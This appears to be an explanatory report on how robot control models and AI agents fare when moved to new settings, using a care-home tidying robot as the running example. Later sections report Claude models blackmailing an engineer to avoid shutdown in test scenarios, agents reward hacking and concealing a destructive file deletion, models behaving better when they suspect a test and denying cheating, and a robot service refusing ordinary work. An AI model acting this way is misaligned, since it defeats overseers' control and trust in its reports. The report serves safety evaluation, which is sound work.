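Moving the camera or the arm lowers a robot's success rate far more than changing the lighting or the tabletop. The robot's policy has learned which movement goes with which picture, and either move breaks that link. If someone raises the camera, a mug on the same spot of the table appears lower in the picture, and the arm may reach for the wrong place. A dimmer lamp changes the mug's colour in the picture but not its position. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a good deal because it moves with the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist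 camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after camera changes.

MCF-Proto describes each movement relative to a frame of reference inferred from the scene, which makes it less sensitive to viewpoint. It succeeds 66% of the time from a new starting pose, ten times π0's rate, but still fails about one time in three. Other recent results are mixed. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% across 10,030 altered ones, with no extra training. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports that the success rate of GR00T N1.7, an earlier relative of NVIDIA's GR00T 2, fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% across three camera-shift settings. Models have improved since 2025, but mounting the camera higher, as the care-home installer does, is still one of the riskier changes.

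A policy can fail when it is moved to a different robot body. Many policies output joint angles, and the same angles put the gripper of a longer arm in a different place. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) measures this in simulation, on arms that were absent from the training data. With joint-angle commands, two models each had success rates below 5% on two of the arms. Commands that describe the gripper's movement as seen from the camera transfer better, and with them the Qwen model reached 22.8% on one of those arms.

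Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a much better result. The model folded laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms, although nobody had recorded laundry folding on them. It succeeded as often as expert operators who averaged 375 hours of practice but had never folded laundry with those arms. The training data did include the arms doing other jobs, so the test was easier than one with entirely unknown arms.

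### How small errors grow

Compounding errors become more serious as tasks get longer. Baik and Lee (2026) note in *SimVLA* that small errors can leave a mobile robot with an altered viewpoint, a badly placed base or a missed grasp, and demonstrations seldom show how to recover from these.

A simple model shows how fast the damage can grow. Suppose a task has T steps, and the robot has a probability ε of making an error at each step while its situation is still familiar. In the worst case, the first error takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step goes wrong too. An error at the first step then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on down to one. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives an upper limit:

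expected bad steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

For long tasks this limit is close to εT²/2, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples it. If the robot could recover immediately from each error, the expected number of bad steps would be only εT, which doubles when the length doubles.

With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, a robot that never recovers makes about 11 bad steps on average, while one that always recovers makes 0.5. Over 100 steps, the averages are about 37 and 1. The growth eventually slows because a robot can't make more bad steps than the task has.

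A buyer may care more about whether the robot finishes without any errors. If each step works 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of finishing a 50-step task without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 200 steps, it is about 13%. To finish 50 steps without an error 95% of the time, the robot would need each step to work about 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are seldom independent. They may cluster in a few runs, for example those in one dark bedroom. More than 61% of runs would then be free of errors for the same average reliability, but the bad runs would contain many. A robot that picks up a sock it has dropped also does better than this calculation suggests. Still, longer tasks do tend to fail more often in practice. The model in *RoboSeed* succeeded in all 500 attempts at one group of standard LIBERO tasks but in only 92% of attempts at the group with the longest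 tasks. A care home can therefore make a policy less likely to succeed just by giving it a longer job than any private house would.

Developers can reduce compounding errors by training a policy on the situations its own actions lead to. Baik and Lee ran their policy in varied simulated rooms and added 22,000 of the runs to its training data, which improved its performance in unfamiliar real places. Errors compound in the same way when software agents make a long series of tool calls, but these agents have an advantage where they can check an intermediate result, undo a bad edit and continue from a familiar state.

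### Rules that only worked in training

A robot may also move competently but do the wrong thing. If two rules lead to the same actions in every demonstration, they have the same training loss, so the data do not determine which one the policy learns. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to follow the wrong rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested which rules some VLA models had learned. The original instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot fetched the dressing anyway. A rule such as "in this scene, reach for this spot" would explain all these results,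 and a model following it would still get a nearly perfect score on the original test.

Fei and colleagues found much the same with instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one, evidently because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Blank instructions made it clearly worse only on long tasks. The researchers then asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the usual request was for alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero across such changes of target, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The fairly high scores for reworded instructions in the table above are therefore misleading, since rewording hardly affects a model that makes little use of the words.

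Robots trained on more varied data cope better with change. When objects were in unfamiliar positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero on one group of LIBERO tasks, while π0.5, which had broader training data, succeeded 38% of the time. The later π0.7 can often follow instructions that contradict the patterns in its training data, such as putting dishes in the rubbish and rubbish with the dishes. But no amount of variety can separate every pair of rules that produce the same actions in training. In 200 private homes, for example, "put away what nobody needs" and "put away whatever is on the floor" would lead to nearly the same actions.

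Staff will probably report a robot that gropes at the air, but perhaps not one that carries a walking frame neatly to a cupboard.

### Norms that nobody built in

Sometimes a robot has learned its task correctly, but the task itself is wrong for the new place. In a private home, people usually scrape a half-eaten dinner into the bin. In a care home, a nurse may need to see how much a resident ate before anyone takes the tray away, because a frail person who stops eating may be ill. A robot trained in private homes recognises the tray, grips it securely and takes it to the right sink before the nurse has seen what was left.

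Better vision or a steadier grip would only make the robot clear the trays faster. Success rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because testers score a task against criteria they wrote beforehand. In Figure's tidying test, for example, a robot that respected a child's wish to leave a toy out would have failed.

Local norms also vary between people in the same building and change over time. One resident wants her door shut, while her neighbour is frightened by a closed door. After a fall, a resident may need things within reach that staff used to put away. No developer can record demonstrations of all this, so someone at the site has to supply the norms and keep them current. Telling the robot would be the easiest way to do this, so it is a more serious problem that some policies hardly use their instructions.

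### Robots in real homes and workplaces

Changing one feature at a time helps isolate a cause, but when a robot moves to a new building, nearly everything changes at once. Some robots have coped with this quite well. For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained a model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, together with data from other robots and the web. It then tested the model in three homes not in the training data. In all three, the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and other items in a drawer, with ten trials per task.

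The company also tested how much variety a model needs. It trained versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and at 104 it roughly matched that of a model that had training data from the test homes. This result also depended on the other training data, since a version trained only on the mobile robots' recordings did much worse.

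Training in varied simulations may also help. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that a simulation-trained policy succeeded 90% of the time on ten tasks in a real workroom, compared with 27% for a version of π0.5. Each task had only three trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Baik and Lee got a less encouraging result when they fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen. The robot completed an average of 67.8% of a task's steps in that kitchen, 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The comparison is imperfect because the kitchen tests covered five tasks, the pantry three and the home two. But performance also fell sharply within the kitchen when the researchers moved the furniture and changed the lighting, and going from 50 to 200 demonstrations helped little. Their own model, trained without real-world data, held up much better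 in the pantry and the home.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial, ran 5,699 paired comparisons in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site an evaluator made up a task from the objects available. Two systems then attempted it one after the other on the same robot, and the evaluator did not know which was which. The systems were five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models, none of which had been prepared for the particular task.

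In six categories of task, including stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated easy and 0.4% on the hardest, where the robots made very little progress before failing.

These results are far below Figure's 56%. The robots and the scoring differed, but the gap is probably mainly because Figure tested familiar chores, while in RoboColosseum both the place and the task were new. The care home would fall between the two, with familiar tidying in an unfamiliar building and some new work, such as collecting meal trays.

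It can also be hard to tell what is new to a model. When π0.7 made a fair but incomplete attempt at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, Physical Intelligence searched its training data for examples of air fryers. After a long search, it found two recordings of a robot closing one and some material in a public dataset. A developer that cannot easily list what its model was trained on will struggle to give a customer an exact account of the model's build context.

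### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Fine-tuning works well for the tasks in the new data. In a separate part of RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned each VLA model on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot at the test site, and then ran 25 trials. Averaged over five tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials on a Franka research arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. Both rates are far higher than any system reached without preparation, although the tasks were different.

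The gains were uneven. One model opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in a holder, while another placed the marker in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer. On a humanoid, all the models failed every trial of every task, even after fine-tuning. The evaluators also had to abandon two sets of trials for safety reasons, one of them after a single attempt. A model's rank before fine-tuning was a poor guide to its rank afterwards, so a buyer can't safely use a general ranking to choose a model for a particular site.

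The demonstrations came from the test site, so these figures show how well a model can learn one place. The fall from 67.8% to 21.3% in Baik and Lee's trials shows what can happen when a model is moved to another. Fine-tuning in effect gives the robot a new, narrower build context. The tidying robot's 150 demonstrations (an illustrative number) come from an empty wing, so they may make it very good at working there without preparing it for an occupied one.

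Fine-tuning can also remove skills the model already had. It adjusts the parameters those skills depend on, but the loss covers only the new examples, so it can fall when a change improves the handling of trays and damages the response to an unusual request. Instruction-following is particularly vulnerable. Suppose every recording from the dining room shows the robot clearing trays, always with the same instruction. The policy can then do perfectly well in training by responding only to the room and ignoring the instruction. If a nurse later tells the robot to leave one tray alone, it may clear the tray anyway. "Stop" may fail too if it is just another instruction to the same policy, so a stop command should reach the motors by some other route.

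This may be how the models in the LIBERO tests came to ignore their instructions. But neither Fei and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues compared the same models before and after fine-tuning, so their results do not establish that fine-tuning was the cause.

Developers have several ways to limit the loss. One is to keep broader data in the training data, as the NEO-VLA team did. In the π0.5 experiments, leaving out the web data made no significant difference to how well the robot did household chores, but it made the robot noticeably worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from its robot data. An integrator who tested only the chores would have missed this decline.

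Another method, knowledge insulation, is meant to preserve the language backbone's core knowledge while the action decoder learns (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026, *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*). A new decoder starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large and would change the backbone in unhelpful ways. Baik and Lee blocked the decoder's corrections from reaching the backbone in the first stage of training, and let them through only once the decoder had settled.

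Developers can also change less of the system. Physical Intelligence coached π0.7 through the air fryer task with spoken step-by-step instructions, which worked much better than a single command. It then used those instructions to fine-tune only the higher-level policy that decides the next step, so the robot could do the task without a coach. This needs no new recordings of movements, but the lower-level policy must follow instructions well.

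These methods mostly protect knowledge and skill, and there is less evidence that they protect caution. A chatbot can refuse a request in words, but a VLA model's action decoder produces a movement for any input, including random letters. Developers can add an option to decline or train the model on demonstrations of slow, careful movement, but later fine-tuning could weaken either safeguard. RoboColosseum recorded success, progress and safety stops, none of which would show whether fine-tuning had made a robot less careful around people.

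### What carries over in language models

A chat model's learned refusals depend on the same parameters as the rest of its behavior, so fine-tuning on a company's ordinary documents, with no refusals among the examples, can unintentionally weaken its refusals. A restraint can also fail to carry over to a new setting even if nobody has fine-tuned the model.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as agents in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chat conversations without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it did not carry over to agents. The researchers think that where safety training leaves a gap, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training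 text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation.

They then compared several kinds of extra training on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three types of scenario. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
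|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI declines similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI declines and explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice conversations look least like the test, because the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks, without using tools. Yet training on them worked as well as training on a far larger set of examples that closely resembled the test, and it led to better results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test carried over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training data. After such training, a good test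 score also no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere.

The quality of the explanations mattered. In the final step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they did not resemble the test scenarios. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to ordinary chat exercises also produced a small improvement.

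The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. This is encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues chose exercises that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show that the benefits would last if a customer fine-tuned the model to handle invoices or warehouse orders. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that most of their experiments used small and mid-sized models.

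Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of intended values and then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. An integrator therefore can't predict the effect of fine-tuning from the new examples alone, and will usually know little about the earlier training.

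Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that a few methods carried over well and others hardly did. Neither gives reason to assume that a model that behaves well as a chatbot will behave well as an agent.

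The same doubt now applies to robots, because general-purpose models can control them directly. In 901 of the RoboColosseum comparisons, a general-purpose model competed against a VLA model, making more progress in 394 and less in 265. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were clearly ahead on average, while Grok 4.7 was behind. A general-purpose model keeps its alignment training when it controls a robot, but that training was mostly in text. RoboColosseum measured how much of each task the robots completed and did not test whether the models would refuse a task when they should.

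## Testing safety before use in a new setting

A safety evaluation should begin with a description of the new setting, written by someone who has spent time there. In the care home, the integrator would walk the corridors both at noon and at night, and ask staff which residents use walking frames, wander or have allergies. The evaluators then list what could go wrong, choose scenarios that would reveal those problems, run them in simulation and on the robot, and use the results to decide what the robot may do there.

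The description should also cover the provider's terms, which may rule out the planned use before testing begins. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for Google DeepMind's reasoning model, forbids customers to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. The ban extends to any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which probably includes a home for frail residents. If the tidying robot ran on this model, the care home would have to choose another model or get the company's agreement before testing made sense. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also acknowledges that the company has not tested its models on every make of robot.

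### Listing hazards with STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that break. They are of limited use when a robot puts the walking frame in a cupboard, because the robot is working as its developers built it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades, treats an accident as a loss of control. People and machines keep a system within certain limits, and harm becomes possible when the system leaves them, even if every part is working. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI.

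The analysis has four steps. The first is to name the losses people want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. In the care home, a resident could break a hip (the loss) because they need a walking frame and have none within reach (the hazard). Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the robot must never leave a resident without their frame.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can instruct whom and what information comes back. The care-home manager sets the robot's schedule, the night nurse can pause it, its planner picks the next job, and its policy moves the arms. Information comes back through camera images, a status screen and an incident list. The analysts may already see a gap in the drawing. For example, if a resident needs a walking frame after a fall, the nurse updates the care plan, but the robot has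 no access to it.

In the third step, the analysts take each instruction in the drawing and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example in the care home |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The nurse doesn't pause the robot, because its screen shows only "tidying" |
| It causes harm in this situation | The planner sends a resident's walking frame to the cupboard |
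| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The robot clears a tray before the nurse has seen how much the resident ate |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The gripper lets go of a laundry bag before the trolley is holding its weight |

The last step is to look for causes. Barrett and colleagues examine each part of the control loop: the rule the controller follows, its model of the situation, the process it controls, and the sensors, actuators and delays. The frame could end up in the cupboard because the robot's rule treats everything on the floor as clutter. The robot's model of the situation could also be out of date, or poor camera images in dim light could lead it to mistake the frame for a clothes rack. These causes need different tests. A tester can check the camera by dimming the lights, but checking for an outdated model of the situation means changing a care plan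 during a trial.

STPA lists hazards without estimating their probabilities, and the list depends on what the analysts know. A team without a nurse would probably miss the meal tray. Barrett and colleagues also limit their version to a simple structure, leaving multiple AI agents and mixed teams of human and AI controllers for later. A care home with a manager, several nurses and a robot is already more complicated than that structure.

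### What safety benchmarks measure

Evaluators can turn each hazard into test scenarios and take others from published benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in how much of the robot's work they cover. Some test only a model's judgement, others test its plans, and a few test what happens when it acts.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a test of safety judgement. One AI model wrote scenarios based on injuries in American emergency-department reports, another criticised the drafts, and five people answered the safety questions for each scenario. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help.

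The benchmark has 319 of these written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. Each image comes with a physical limit for the robot, such as a maximum load, and the model has to point to objects the robot can safely handle. In September 2025, three leading models identified the likely injury from text 92.3% of the time on average, but the top scores were 74% for judging the effect of an action and 66% for rating the danger that remained after it. On the images, even the best model broke the stated limit in 38.6% of cases.

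For the videos, models had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human answers by about 0.75 seconds on average. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so a 0.75-second delay could make an intervention useless.

Those models are now more than a year old. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing nearby people. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and had it resume work once the area was clear.

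*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests planning in a simulated environment, using tasks whose dangers are stated or implied. Even the best agents of the time struggled to reject hazardous tasks. Switching to a better language model improved their plans but hardly improved their awareness of danger. *AGENTSAFE* also uses hazardous instructions but covers perception, planning and execution, which can help a tester tell whether a robot failed to notice a danger or noticed it and carried on.

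*IS-Bench* (2025) tests agents on household tasks in which their own actions can create danger. It has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 hazards, and it scores whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point in the task, such as turning off a hob after cooking. The agents tested at its release completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely.

RoboRisk covers the whole loop, from instruction to movement. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, and people judged the outcomes. Some tasks are ones the robot should refuse, such as putting a phone in water. In others, the request is harmless but the obvious way to carry it out is unsafe, as when a laptop stands between a cup and its coaster. Danger can also appear partway through a task, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket the robot is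 about to fill, or depend on something the robot should remember, such as that a pan has been on the heat. Other tasks test whether misleading text in the scene can divert the robot.

The scoring counts potential harm as harm, so a robot that carries a knife over someone's hand fails even if it doesn't drop the knife. The models did moderately well at refusing dangerous tasks and reacting to sudden events, but poorly on harmless requests that called for a safer plan. GPT-6 Astra, for example, delivered a cup of milk to the right basket but carried it over a power strip. Most of the care home's hazards are of this kind, since nobody there is likely to ask the robot to hurt anyone. Memory failures were rare, but Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy.

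GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest harm rates and completed the most tasks safely. Zhu and colleagues think this may reflect better spatial reasoning. The result is more encouraging than that of *SafeAgentBench*, which found in 2024 that planning ability improved without much gain in safety.

A low harm rate can also mean that a robot does very little. Zhu and colleagues tested the Dream API, a cloud service for controlling robots, on a smaller set of simulated tasks. It caused no harm in 39 runs but completed only 28.2% of them safely, and it would not move a plate after the user mentioned a peanut allergy. A care home needs to know both the harm rate and the safe completion rate, because staff will soon stop using a robot that refuses most of its work, or will look for ways around its refusals.

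Benchmarks are a reasonable way to reject unsuitable models early, but they can't show that a model is safe to use in a particular building. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a safety result on *IS-Bench* depends on the benchmark's tasks and simulator. Google DeepMind's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to the work of controlling a robot. According to the company's *Evals*, it tests whether an agent refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers protective stops, avoids giving a VLA model tasks it is unlikely to complete, and asks for help when instructions are unclear. A care-home robot needs all these abilities, but *ARC* (2026) calls the benchmark insufficient on its own because it does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

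### Choosing instructions systematically

Staff will word requests in ways that no developer wrote down. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLA models in simulation on ten LIBERO tasks. All four completed every task when given the original instructions. The researchers then reworded each instruction in 13 ways that kept its meaning, without changing the scene or starting positions. Success rates over 130 runs per model fell to 48% for OpenVLA, 81% for UniVLA, 88% for OpenVLA-OFT and 92% for π0.5.

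The researchers also generated new requests by combining patterns such as "put X on Y" with the objects in one kitchen scene, which gave 234 possible instructions. To avoid running them all, they used pairwise testing, a software engineering technique in which every pair of choices appears together in at least one test. For example, each object appears at least once with each destination and with each type of action. This reduced the set to 90 instructions, and the researchers removed three that were already benchmark tasks, leaving 87.

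A language model judged 24 of the 87 instructions to be feasible, 62 infeasible and one hazardous. Human reviewers who could not see these labels agreed in 74 cases, and most of the disagreements concerned whether "put X in Y" makes sense when Y is not a container. None of the four models completed any of the 24 feasible ones.

What the robots did instead matters more for safety. In 43 of its 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training. Thirteen runs created dangers that the instructions hadn't called for. The robot tipped over a wine bottle during failed grasps, dropped a bowl from a height and, when told to put a rack in the stove, turned the stove on and left it on. If a tester had recorded only "not completed", these runs would have looked the same as ones in which the arm stayed still.

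The models had been fine-tuned on a small set of tasks, so their total failure on new ones is weak evidence about models with much broader training, but the method is useful either way. For illustration, an evaluator of the tidying robot could list six kinds of object, four types of room, four kinds of bystander and three levels of light, which gives 288 combinations. Pairwise testing could cover every pair of items from different lists in about two dozen trials, because the two longest lists form 24 pairs.

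However, some hazards need three conditions at once, and a pairwise test set may miss them. The robot might handle a walking frame correctly in dim light, and when a resident is standing beside it, but fail when a resident reaches for the frame in dim light. Evaluators should therefore also test the combinations that the hazard analysis identified as dangerous.

### Simulators, world models and real trials

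Simulation lets evaluators repeat a dangerous scene hundreds of times without endangering anyone. They can trust the results only to the extent that robots behave the same way in reality. NVIDIA reports that policy rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. In RoboArena, volunteers run two policies and compare them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that some teams did not finish the comparisons they had accepted, and that the leaderboard now marks models with few results.

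A reliable ranking helps a buyer choose between models, but a care home can't use it to work out how often the top-ranked model will fail, because a simulator that underestimated every model's failure rate by half would still rank them all correctly.

RoboRisk allows a rough comparison of harm. The table gives results for the models alone, before Zhu and colleagues added a separate safety layer. Each simulated rate comes from 276 runs.

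| Model | Harm rate in simulation | Harmful runs out of 13 on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 |

Of the three models tested both in simulation and on a real robot, GPT-6.1 Sol did worst in both settings, and all three had higher harm rates on the real robot. But the results can't measure the difference between settings, because there were too few physical tests and they used a different mix of tasks. Five harmful runs out of 13 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 68%.

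Results in simulation and on the real robot differed more clearly when people were present. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near a person. On the real robot, neither they nor Claude Opus 5.5 nor Gemini 4 Argon ever safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed someone a small knife, and in many trials the robot never began the required movement. Zhu and colleagues call this the Human-Presence Gap. A care-home robot works near people all day, so simulated trials could greatly overestimate how much useful work it will do.

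Real trials carry their own risks. Zhu and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests after it moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary tests. In other trials, Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and a camera on the robot's wrist. Luna's 61% harm rate in simulation would have been reason enough to keep it away from people, and screening out such models is probably the best use of a simulator. Evaluators can test the models that pass on a real robot, first in an empty room, then with dummies and spare walking frames, and later with trained staff. Basic functions should be shown to work in these tests before the robot is used around residents.

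A third option is to test the policy in a learned world model, which predicts the scene instead of using a hand-built one. Developers can train the world model on recordings from the actual building, so it may capture details that a simulator leaves out, such as worn carpets and odd lighting. It is still weakest on unusual events, such as a resident grabbing the robot's arm for support. If the policy and the world model learned from the same recordings, they may also share blind spots, which the test would not reveal.

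Evaluators can check either substitute by running the same few dozen scenarios in it and on the real robot. They should compare individual outcomes as well as averages, because the simulated robot and the real one may fail equally often for unrelated reasons, for example if the first drops trays and the second bumps into chairs.

### How many trials are enough

In Rachman and colleagues' example, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability makes 100 errors a day. To make only one error a day, it would need to be 99.99% reliable.

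A run of successful trials can support such a claim, but the run has to be long. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

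p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the evaluators need about 47,000 trials in total.

With the separate safety layer, four of the models in RoboRisk caused no harm in 13 physical runs each. That is an improvement, but at 95% confidence, each model's true harm rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 21%. Rejecting a robot takes far less testing than approving one. Two harmful runs out of 13 are enough to conclude, at the same confidence level, that the true rate on those tasks is above 2.8%. The tasks were deliberately hazardous, so neither figure is a rate per ordinary movement.

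Simulation makes it possible to run large numbers of tests. The RoboRisk runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 245 seconds each. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take 85 days one after another, or less than a day on 100 machines. Tests on a physical robot can't be sped up this way. If the tidying robot entered 20 occupied bedrooms a night (an illustrative number), 30,000 entries would take about four years.

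It is tempting to count movements instead, since 30,000 of them take only three days. But movements made in one room on one evening share the same light, furniture and resident, so they are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula that gives the effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of movements per visit, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a visit are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 movements per visit and ρ = 0.1 (both illustrative), 30,000 movements give about as much information as 970 independent trials. The upper bound then rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%, or 30 errors a day. Visiting more rooms would therefore lower the bound more than staying longer in each.

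Trials from the old setting are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike. The developer of the tidying robot may have run 30,000 trials in private homes without a failure. At the care home, one movement in ten might be close to a frail person. If none of the movements in the earlier trials were, the robot could fail every time in that situation and still have the same record. The evaluators could reasonably keep the old trials as evidence of how well the robot grips a sock, but they need new trials wherever the people, the objects or the norms have changed.

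Errors also differ in importance, and an overall rate counts a dropped sock the same as a missing walking frame, so it makes more sense to set a target for each hazard. If the robot passes a frame that a resident needs 40 times a night (again illustrative), it does so 14,600 times a year. To show that it will remove fewer than one a year on average, the evaluators would need about 44,000 encounters without a mistake, which is more than any care home will run. It would be easier to mark the racks where the frames are kept as off limits on the robot's map and test whether it stays out of them.

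### Software agents that cheat or recognise a test

Software agents can go through thousands of trials quickly because their environment is easy to copy. But an agent may find a way to score well without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking. The benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

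*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios spanning 11 environments, with Gray Swan repeating each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The tidying robot makes a similar mistake when it clears the floor by removing a frame that somebody needs.

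Cheating rates varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company choosing an agent can safely act on a gap of 50 percentage points, but the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is less useful. The 25 scenarios can't represent every company's files, permissions and customs, and a few unfamiliar situations could easily reverse the order.

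Grok 4.7 also did worst in the physical RoboRisk tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm it caused to unstable movement, so the result doesn't show that cheating and physical harm have a common cause.

A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. If s is the share of runs in which it suspects one, the harm rate that evaluators observe is

s × (harm rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (harm rate otherwise)

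For example, a model might cause harm in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs, evaluators will measure a harm rate of 2.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of runs in real use, the harm rate there will be 9.1%. More trials of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 9.1%.

Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, then compare the runs with and without those signs. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and asking the model afterwards may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. More realistic tests, built from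 a company's own past work, should reduce such suspicion because they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

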